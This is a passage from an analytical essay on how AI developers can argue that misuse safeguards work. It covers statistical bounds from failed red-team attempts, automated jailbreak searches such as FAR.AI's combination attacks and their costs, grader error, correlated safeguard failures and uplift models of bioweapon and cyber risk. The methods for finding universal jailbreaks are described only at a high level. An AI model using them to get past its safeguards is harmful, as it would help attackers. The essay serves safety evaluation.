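The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If *p* were above this bound, at least 95% of such tests would produce at least one success.

| Failed attempts | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The first row applies to Astra's four private red teams. If we count each organisation as one attempt and suppose that OpenAI chose them at random from all similar organisations, the result is consistent with about half of such organisations being able to break the model. Counting each tester or each hour as an attempt would give a tighter bound, but those attempts would not be independent.

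The same rule works for time. If jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate, finding none in *H* hours means the rate is probably below 3/*H* per hour. Anthropic's first campaign found none in 3,000 hours, which puts the upper bound at one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the 3,700 hours of the public challenge could have produced three or four universal jailbreaks, and it produced one. The two efforts tested different versions of the classifiers, so this is not a clean check on the arithmetic, but the first result was not a strong reason to expect the public challenge to find none.

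A low bound per attacker may not be low enough. If 300 testers all fail, the upper bound on each attacker's chance of success is 1%. If 1,000 similar people then attack the released model, ten successes would be consistent with that bound, and one may be enough to defeat the safeguards if the successful attacker shares the method.

What counts as an attempt also matters. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. A developer could truthfully report that more than 96% of attacks failed, even though every model was vulnerable. At that success rate, a person who made 100 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

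The bound applies only to attackers like those tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 automated attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026), although the Institute's experts had broken the same model in every round before launch. FAR.AI's result limits the success rate of attacks assembled in its way to roughly 0.2%, but the Institute attacked in other ways. For the same reason, a null result cannot cover techniques invented later. It can cover attackers who are weaker than the testers, but only if the testers are better at everything that matters, so the argument depends heavily on the choice of testers.

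Members of a red team share ideas, tools and blind spots. If one of them fails because nobody on the team knows the right technique, the others will fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, where all the attempts succeed or fail together, a thousand failures provide no more evidence than one, and the upper bound on the attack success rate is 95%.

Survey statisticians make a rough correction for this by dividing the total number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts each team makes and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts in a team. If ten teams make 30 attempts each and there is no correlation, they provide 300 attempts and a bound of 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide the equivalent of about 19 attempts, and the bound is around 14%. A developer cannot estimate the correlation from the test itself, because every attempt failed, and would have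 to use earlier exercises in which some attacks succeeded.

The rule also assumes that the safeguards stay the same throughout testing. If the developer changes them between rounds, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier attempts tested a different system. Failed attempts from those rounds count towards *n* only with a further argument that the changes made nothing worse.

### Whose red team should count for most?

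If a red team breaks the safeguards, it hardly matters who employed the testers, because anyone can check the finding by repeating the attack. But if the red team fails to break them, the reader has to trust that the testers were capable and tried hard.

In-house testers can have the deepest access and can work continuously. With Astra, OpenAI's own effort found jailbreaks, while the four outside organisations found none that qualified. Much of OpenAI's effort had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so the comparison is partly between levels of access. But an in-house team works for the company that wants to release the model, and its members may hold equity. I would therefore give full weight to the jailbreaks it finds and rather little to its failure to find any, which any reader should at least discount.

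Contractors are further from the launch decision, and a contract can tie their pay to success. OpenAI uses firms that have tested several of its models, so they don't start from scratch each time. Testing of GPT-5.6 lasted more than a month. But a firm with a long relationship may want the next contract, and experience with one company's safeguards might narrow the attacks it thinks of. Mixing established firms with new ones would help.

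A government team doesn't depend on developers for business. Britain's AI Security Institute has about 100 staff, and The Indian Express reports that it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. But it has no regulatory power and gets no information about how companies train their models. It keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot always tell what it tested or for how long. It also competes for staff with companies that pay far more. Few governments could copy it soon. The British government has backed it with £360 million, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

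Public bounties bring in people no developer would have thought to hire, and the payment rule gives them a clear reason to succeed. Null results from bounties are the hardest to interpret because the developer doesn't know how many skilled people seriously took part, or whether someone found a jailbreak and kept it. To partly address the second problem, Clymer et al. propose buying jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. Bounties can also run for as long as the model is available, so they suit the period after release.

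A team's record helps indicate how much weight its null result deserves. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks the safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong, and that no team would find a jailbreak in strong ones. If a team finds a jailbreak in half of all systems with weak safeguards, its null result lowers the chance that these safeguards are weak from 50% to 33%. If a team finds one in 95% of such systems, the chance falls to about 5%. The Institute's record so far is much closer to the second team's, so a null result from it would be unusually informative. OpenAI's account of red-teaming Astra includes no jailbreak test by the Institute.

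## What can automated evaluations add?

A red-team exercise takes skilled people weeks, so a developer cannot repeat it every time a classifier is adjusted. In an automated evaluation, software sends the protected model many requests and scores the answers. Every model gets the same test, so the results are useful for comparing models and for noticing when an update has weakened a safeguard. They are much less useful for showing that a determined attacker would fail.

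### Refusal rates on fixed requests

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that a model declines. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a more elaborate benchmark of just over 1,000 prompts about mass-casualty weapons, political violence and crime, about half of which are public. Experts wrote each prompt to get past a model's safeguards and paired it with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer would help someone cause harm. Three AI models answer the questions by majority vote, and the tested model's risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers.

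A model could get a perfect risk score by refusing everything, so each prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it. The over-refusal score is the share of these harmless prompts that a model refuses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had a risk score of 13% but refused 21% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.5% of them but had a risk score of 74%. But developers can improve both scores at once. Claude Opus 4, when it reasoned before answering, had a risk score of 25% and an over-refusal score of 2%, compared with 30% and 13% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

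Over-refusal matters to a safety case because if the safeguards annoy enough customers, the developer will probably loosen them after launch, and the earlier test results will no longer describe the product. Small changes to the product can also change the results. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives FORTRESS safety scores (100 minus the risk score) of 58.4 for a model on its own and 67.0 for the same model with the standing instructions that its developer adds automatically.

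Even a very high refusal rate on a fixed list of requests is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts, because it doesn't measure what happens when someone rewords a refused request and tries again. Two models can do equally well on such a list and still differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 showed. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, sent four models 360 harmful requests ten times each, without any jailbreak. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave a harmful answer to just one of the 360. But when the researchers tried 1,500 jailbreaks on each model, they found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

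Adding known jailbreaks to the fixed list helps somewhat. MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* defines a "Resilience Gap" as the drop in a system's rate of safe answers under publicly known attacks. But resistance to known attacks may not extend to new ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These were mostly research defences, tested one at a time, so the layered safeguards on a commercial model may hold up better.

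In a safety case, a high refusal rate can support the claim that a casual user will not get harmful help just by asking. A low rate is reason enough to fix the safeguards before paying for a red team.

### Detection and false alarms

A classifier's detection rate is the share of harmful exchanges it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless exchanges it flags by mistake. The developer chooses how suspicious an exchange must look before the classifier flags it. Lowering this threshold raises both rates, so a developer can easily make either one look good when considered alone.

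Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran Anthropic's newer classifiers on real traffic and flagged 0.05% of it, down from 0.38% for the earlier version. In the newer system, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage therefore adds a little computing time instead of causing a customer's request to be refused.

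Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags, because so few users are attackers. Suppose a classifier screens a million harmless exchanges and 100 harmful ones, and catches 90% of the harmful ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it raises 500 false alarms and 90 correct flags, so about 15% of its flags are correct. At a rate of 0.38%, only about 2% are. A developer that plans to ban attackers needs more evidence than a single flag, and its safety case should allow for the time it takes to gather that evidence.

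The false-alarm rate also depends on who is asking. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives a rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from a general test of knowledge, but 26% on chemistry questions from a much harder science test. A working chemist might therefore trigger false alarms far more often than the average user. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) measures false alarms separately for different kinds of traffic, including harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals.

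Detection rates have the same weakness as refusal rates, since the developer can only measure them on attacks it already has.

### FAR.AI's search for jailbreaks

An automated attack search is closer to what an attacker does. Software assembles many possible jailbreaks, tries them, and keeps the ones that work.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and the researchers tried 1,500 combinations on each model. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The 360 harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 in each. To save money, the researchers first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain. They retested those that worked at least half the time on 24 more, and ran only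 those that passed again on all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attempts | From 500 guided attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

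The red-teamer's experience made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the guided jailbreaks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The costs in the table come from the random search, so they apply to an unskilled attacker who has FAR.AI's software. The random search was still a good guide to the weak points, since it did best on nearly the same combinations of model and domain as the expert did (a rank correlation of 0.93).

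For Grok and Gemini, the average cost of a universal jailbreak is the money spent divided by the number found. This doesn't work when the number is zero, so in that case Timm and colleagues apply the 3/*n* rule and divide by 3 instead. Their $14,200 is therefore already the 95% lower bound on the average cost. Dividing it by 3 again, to get about $4,700, would apply the rule twice.

The $14,200 bound applies to the average cost, although Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much. If the average were exactly $14,200 and every dollar bought the same chance of success, about 7% of attackers would succeed within their first $1,000. The same figure appears wherever the random search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology. Separate estimates for each model would probably differ, because the cost of an attempt depends on the model's price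 and the length of its answers. The figure therefore looks more like the limit of what this search could detect than a measurement of any one model.

The search also left out methods that learn from a model's responses, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. This may partly explain why human experts broke GPT-5.6 Sol but FAR.AI's search did not.

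FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is defined using the same techniques. A model meets it only if it has no known or easily discovered jailbreak of these kinds that reliably gets help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Failing the standard is a serious defeater for a safety case. A developer whose threat model includes a novice with $30,000 can hardly dismiss a jailbreak that costs $58 to find, especially when other companies already use publicly described defences that would have stopped it. Passing is much weaker evidence, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* itself describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

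A developer can also repeat the search on each new version to see where its safeguards have changed. The guided search found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better in the other four domains.

### Errors by the grader

People cannot read several hundred thousand answers, so evaluators usually use AI models to grade which attacks succeeded. FAR.AI checked its automated graders against human judgements of 600 answers. The graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

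Missing this many is a problem because a jailbreak has to work 75% of the time to count. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the graders to record 75%. In biology they missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and not count. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the search did record those ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. The biology safeguards may also be stronger, since filters on Gemini and Grok 4.5 blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model began to answer, far more than in the other domains. Still, finding no jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed only 11%.

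Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not change the ranking, because the graders' error rates were similar across models. But the human check found no successful attacks on the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the sample, so it cannot show how often the graders would miss one.

Other graders can be much worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested several on 596 answers that people had labelled. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. Depending on the grader, a report could therefore count 97 of 100 successful attacks or only 6. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that many AI judges do little better than random guessing on the distorted text that attacks can produce, and that averaging several judges does not fix this. FORTRESS relies on a panel of judges, so its scores may have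 the same problem. A developer that uses an automated grader in a safety case should report how often the grader missed successful attacks in a sample that people checked.

### When safeguards share a weakness

Suppose a developer stacks two classifiers that each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same attack is 1% × 1% = 0.01%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which adding more such layers reduces the chance of failure to one in ten billion, again assuming independence.

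But some attacks might get past both classifiers for the same reason, perhaps because the developer trained them on the same examples. Reliability engineers have a simple way to account for this, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work. The "beta factor", *β*, is the share of each component's failures that come from a common cause. If each classifier misses a share *p* of attacks, the two together miss roughly

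*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first term is the attacks that exploit the shared weakness, and the second is the attacks that happen to get past both classifiers for separate reasons. With *p* = 1%, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards miss | Three safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

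Even if only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the two classifiers miss about eleven times as many attacks as independent classifiers would. A third classifier with the same weakness barely helps. Real attackers look for shared weaknesses, so the fraction of attacks that get through can rise far above 1%.

Some of the best evidence on independence comes from software engineering. Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes similar results for programs written by AI. In one study of 224 problems and 12 models, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Other work it cites found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

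Direct evidence on safeguards is harder to interpret. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes most of the safeguards' tendency to fail together to the requests, since some are easier to get answered whichever safeguard is in place. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes a test of seven layers. The apparent pattern depended on how the researchers labelled the answers, so they left the question open.

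Combining different kinds of safeguard should help. Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier that reads a model's internal activity seems to detect different things from one that reads the text, and that the two together can be stronger than either alone. But extra layers add false alarms. If each of two classifiers wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges and either can block an exchange, together they wrongly block between 1% and 2% of harmless exchanges, according to a formula in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026).

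### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

A test set contains far fewer requests than a model receives after release. By the 3/*n* rule, a million test requests without a failure are consistent with 30,000 failures in ten billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from the same test by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure. Their measure is the request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives the harmful answer when someone sends it.

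The forecast works as follows:

1. Convert each request's elicitation probability *p* into a risk score. One choice is −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. Take the highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line.
3. Extend the line to estimate how high the riskiest of a million or a billion requests would score.

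Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0016%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.028%. Their scores are about −2.4 and −2.1. If every further factor of ten adds another 0.3, the riskiest request in a million will score −1.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 3.6%. Developers could therefore use a test of 1,000 requests in which nothing went wrong to predict that the model will probably fail at some point after launch.

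Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts work for up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested, including for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They used it to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, but the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

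Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the method assumes that the line stays nearly straight far beyond the test data, and that the test set includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. A new universal jailbreak would break the second assumption, because it would be missing from the test set but could become common after launch. The method is therefore better suited to ordinary misuse by large numbers of people than to attackers who design requests to defeat the safeguards.

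The proposed solution is to train the model itself until the forecasts become accurate. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two simplified settings: a game in which a model guards a password and a small simulated world with traps. Both settings are far simpler than a commercial model with layered safeguards.

Developers can also try to study rare failures more directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of a single rare event, which could improve the inputs to Jones and colleagues' method. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour before release. No earlier training method beat the simple approach of sampling answers until the behaviour appears and then training the model on those examples to produce more. But that approach can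 require a very large number of samples for the rarest failures, because the developer has to find some examples before training can start.

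## How do test results become an estimate of risk?

A red team reports how long it took to get past the safeguards, but the release decision depends on how much harm to expect. When that isn't obvious, Clymer and colleagues propose using an "uplift model" to convert the red team's times into expected harm per year.

### The uplift model

The model compares the world without the release to the world with it. It needs these inputs:

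- *a*, the number of attempts per year to cause the harm.
- *D*, the expected damage from one successful attempt, for example in deaths.
- *f*(*t*), the share of attackers who are willing to invest each amount of time *t*.
- *p*₀(*t*), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t* if the developer releases nothing.
- *p*₁(*t*), the same chance with an unprotected model.
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per week to an unprotected model.
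- *E*(*r*), the total time an attacker spends evading the safeguards to get *r* requests answered. This is the evasion-cost curve from the red team.

The risk in each situation is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral weights the chance of success for each amount of time by the share of attackers who spend that long. Using *p*₀ in the formula gives the existing risk, *R*₀, and using *p*₂, the success curve for the protected model, gives the risk after release, *R*₂. The uplift is the difference, *U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀.

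(The paper's equation 2, which gives the existing risk, has a misprint. It uses the unprotected-model curve *p*₁ where the definitions call for *p*₀. Anyone who copied it would find that releasing almost any protected model saves lives.)

Nobody measures *p*₂ directly. The developer derives it from the other inputs:

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose an attacker makes ten requests a week, so 60 requests take six weeks with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards for those 60 requests takes another six weeks, the attacker needs 12 weeks to get equally far. The chance of success after 12 weeks with the protected model therefore equals the chance after six weeks with the unprotected one. Safeguards increase the time needed to reach a given chance of success, and some attackers give up before they succeed.

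### A worked example

In this invented example, the safeguards double the time an attack takes.

| Weeks invested | Share of attackers | Success with no model | With an unprotected model | With a protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 12 | 25% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 40 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Weighted average | | 0.075% | 0.570% | 0.189% |
| Added by the release | | | 0.495% | 0.114% |

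The protected column shows attackers' chance of success with the unprotected model in half the time, at 2, 6 and 20 weeks. Its weighted average is 70% × 0.02% + 25% × 0.3% + 5% × 2% = 0.189%. Subtracting the 0.075% chance that attackers would have without the model leaves 0.114%, so the safeguards cut the added risk per attempt by 77%. With ten attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the release would add 114 expected deaths a year instead of 495.

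The most patient attackers make 5% of the attempts but account for 44% of the added risk that remains. A red team that gives up after a few weeks provides little evidence about these attackers.

The shape of the evasion-cost curve matters as much as its height. The time doubles if every request needs its own jailbreak, but a universal jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find adds only about one working week. The release would then add about 430 deaths a year, a cut of only 13%. This figure and later ones assume straight lines between the known points on the curve. To match the 77% cut, a fixed delay would have to last 11 or 12 weeks, even assuming that attackers stop using the model when it no longer helps them.

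Attackers also differ in how long evasion takes them, so *E*(*r*) is a range of values, and using its average can be badly misleading. Suppose half of the attackers get a ready-made jailbreak and lose no time, while the other half take three times as long to carry out the attack. The average time still doubles, but the release now adds 256 deaths a year instead of 114.

### Which inputs matter most?

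The next table shows the expected deaths per year that the protected model adds when inputs are halved or doubled one at a time. With no inputs changed, the estimate is 114.

| Input | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, or deaths per success | 57 | 228 |
| Share of attackers who invest 40 weeks (the 4-week share adjusts) | 90 | 163 |
| Success with no model | 152 | 39 |
| Success with an unprotected model | 20 | 303 |
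| Extra time caused by the safeguards | 241 | 18 |

The risk estimate depends most on how likely attackers are to succeed with an unprotected model, and almost as much on how much extra time the safeguards add. Capability tests estimate the first and red-teaming estimates the second, so a developer is right to spend heavily on both. Attackers' chance of success with no model also matters more than one might expect, because a protected model adds little if they are already fairly capable.

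Some inputs are more uncertain than others, though the table treats them all alike. An expert might know the success rates to within a factor of two, but the number of attempts only to within a factor of ten either way. The number of attempts would then account for most of the uncertainty, and the estimate could fall anywhere from 11 to 1,140 deaths a year. The 77% cut would stay the same, because attempts and damage multiply the risk equally with and without safeguards. A developer can therefore be much more confident about the share of the added risk that its safeguards remove than about how much harm remains.

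### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs that exaggerate the risk. Without this correction, most of the false assumptions make the estimate too low.

1. Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. This is fairly safe for slow laboratory work. For faster attacks it leaves out real successes, so the estimate is too low.
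2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are evenly spread. If the release tempts more people to try, the estimate is too low. Suppose attempts in the example rise from ten to 20 because of the release. The added deaths rise to 303, more than double, because the newcomers would otherwise have done nothing.
3. Attempts are independent. Links between attempts don't change the average harm as long as each attempt's chance of success stays the same. They do make a very bad year more likely, for example if several attackers use the same jailbreak. If sharing jailbreaks also raises each attacker's chance of success, the average is too low as well.
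4. The AI model affects risk only through the time an attack takes. This can err in either direction.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model. Real attackers can look elsewhere for whatever the safeguards block, so the estimate is too low. The equation even keeps them using the model when they would do better without it. If the safeguards quadrupled the time in the example, the release would appear to prevent about 15 deaths a year.
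6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more. If someone with a jailbreak could use a hundred answers in an afternoon, the estimate is too low.

For the sixth assumption, Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number of requests at an upper bound. This is cautious for tests of patching, because it lets the attacker get more answers before each repair. In the equation for *p*₂, however, it makes the estimate less cautious, because an attacker who needs more answers spends more time evading the safeguards. If attackers in the example need five answers a week instead of ten, and each takes as long to extract as before, the added deaths rise from 114 to 241. A cautious developer would need a high number for the patching tests and a low one for the equation.

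The assumption that safeguards only slow attackers down deserves the most scrutiny. A ban followed by a report to the police may end an attempt altogether, and a missing answer may make the plan fail however long the attacker persists. If reports to the police stopped a fifth of attackers in the example, the release would add 76 deaths a year instead of 114. The model leaves out these effects, so its estimate here is too high.

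On the other hand, an attacker with money can buy a jailbreak instead of spending time finding one. A capable AI model might also make each success more damaging, or persuade people to keep going when they would have given up. Work on cyberattacks suggests that such effects are large. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, their chance of success and the damage per success. None of the four stood out as the main driver across the paper's scenarios. A risk model that assumes AI changes only the success curve would miss much of the increase the paper estimates, so for cyberattacks that assumption probably makes the risk estimate too low.

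### If the safeguards suddenly fail

Clymer and colleagues also use the model to ask how quickly a developer would have to react to a universal jailbreak. They simulate many deployments in which attackers start at random times and a jailbreak makes the safeguards useless at some point.

Attackers partway through an attempt keep their progress when safeguards fail. In the worked example, an attacker who has spent 12 weeks with the protected model has a 0.3% chance of success, the same as after six weeks with an unprotected one. If the safeguards fail at that point, the attacker then progresses at the unprotected rate and reaches 1% after six more weeks, compared with about 0.65% if the safeguards had held.

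In the published simulation, risk climbs quickly after the jailbreak and then levels off. It crosses the developer's threshold after three months. The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by restricting access if necessary, and Clymer and colleagues conclude that this is fast enough.

That leaves the developer two months to notice the problem, because the three months start when the jailbreak appears and the promised one-month response starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk. If attackers kept the jailbreak to themselves for ten weeks, the response would come too late.

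The three months also depend on example inputs, and the simulation adds three assumptions of its own:

- Once the safeguards fail, the model behaves exactly like an unprotected one. This is cautious, because some protection may survive.
- An attacker's further progress depends only on their current chance of success and on the model they are using. This could err either way. Someone who has already done the slow laboratory work may speed up more than the simulation allows, while someone who has been following bad advice may have to start again.
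- The jailbreak does not change how many people try, or when. This is probably too optimistic for a jailbreak that gets into the news.

The printed pseudo-code also appears to count progress made before the jailbreak twice. In the example above, it would give 1.3% instead of 1%. If the actual program does the same, the simulated risk is somewhat too high and the real margin is longer.

### Where the inputs come from

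Red-teaming supplies only *E*(*r*). Capability tests help experts estimate *Q* and the success curve for an unprotected model. The rest (the number of attempts, the damage, attackers' patience and their success without the model) comes from experts' judgement.

Even a good experiment is hard to convert into a success curve. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. In the worked example, an unprotected model makes attackers 7.6 times as likely to succeed overall. These figures may be closer than they look, because an attack requires several tasks in a row. If five tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, and the gains were independent, the whole sequence would become almost six times as likely to succeed. Yet novices with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete all three core tasks,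 so multiplying the gains may be wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study. It recommends measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure separately.

For the overall risk in biology, the largest survey of experts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's answers were:

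| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No further conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening by companies that make DNA | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, the measures remove about 90% of the increase. A developer can't credit all of that reduction to its own safeguards, because the scenario combines protection against jailbreaks with a legal duty on DNA companies to check customers and orders, and a requirement that frontier models be proprietary. In the uplift model, these checks would lower the success curves with or without AI.

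Experts have underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise and overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, so no simple adjustment to their forecasts would correct both errors. Most thought that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In the institute's survey of 77 experts and superforecasters about the laboratory trial, the median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists, who knew the work best, predicted 40%, and superforecasters predicted 16%.

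Learning the trial's result only slightly lowered the forecasters' median estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the original forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. This range narrowed in the second round, but by then the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, so their closer agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

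### Other quantitative risk models

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. He multiplies the number of people with relevant training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps with planning an attack.

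Without safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 1% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. The number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold. This is largely because Righetti assumes that most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained biologists. He also assumes that AI makes the newly capable people more likely to try than before, which the uplift model's second assumption rules out.

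Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% before and 0.6% after. These figures are broadly similar to those from the 2025 survey, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped with both projects and experts in a small field read the same literature.

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models of cyberattacks, each for a different combination of attacker, target and method, and linked the models' inputs to scores on two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts supplied estimates for the model of ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, the researchers used estimates from an AI model playing five different experts. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems available in 2025 raised the expected damage.

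In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts mostly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. When all the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' figures for the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities. In the uplift model, the quantities are *a* and *D*, which no test of the AI model can measure.

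Both projects estimate inherent risk. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so a developer would still need to know how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards in order to find the residual risk.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) include the conditions of release, but only as a single multiplier on the harm. For a model that can sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company network, they calculate that attackers' access would have to fall to about 1.5% of what an ordinary public release would give them to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. They chose the inputs themselves and call the result a target for auditors to check. They don't claim that any existing safeguards meet it. For biology, they judged the evidence too thin to set a numerical limit. Righetti shows that one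 can still calculate a number there, but with a very wide range.

### Is such an uncertain number worth using?

The best argument for putting a number on risk is that the estimate can be checked against what happens. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that nobody can test a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage, whereas a predicted tenfold increase should show up in the next few years' losses. Numbers also help people find where they disagree. If one reviewer calls a release "acceptable" and another calls it "reckless", they may find that they differ only about how many people would try to misuse the model.

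Checking a risk estimate against actual harm works better for cybercrime, which causes losses every year, than for epidemics. Even if the annual risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1%, there will most likely be no epidemic in the next decade. Developers and regulators would have to check the inputs to the estimate instead, for example by repeating the laboratory trial.

The main objection is that the estimate depends on assumptions nobody can verify. Righetti notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, reached very different conclusions from similar models. In the worked example, a developer who halves both the assumed number of attempts and the assumed success rate with an unprotected model gets about 10 deaths a year, while a critic who doubles both gets about 600. A company that wants to release its model could easily settle on the lower assumptions without lying.

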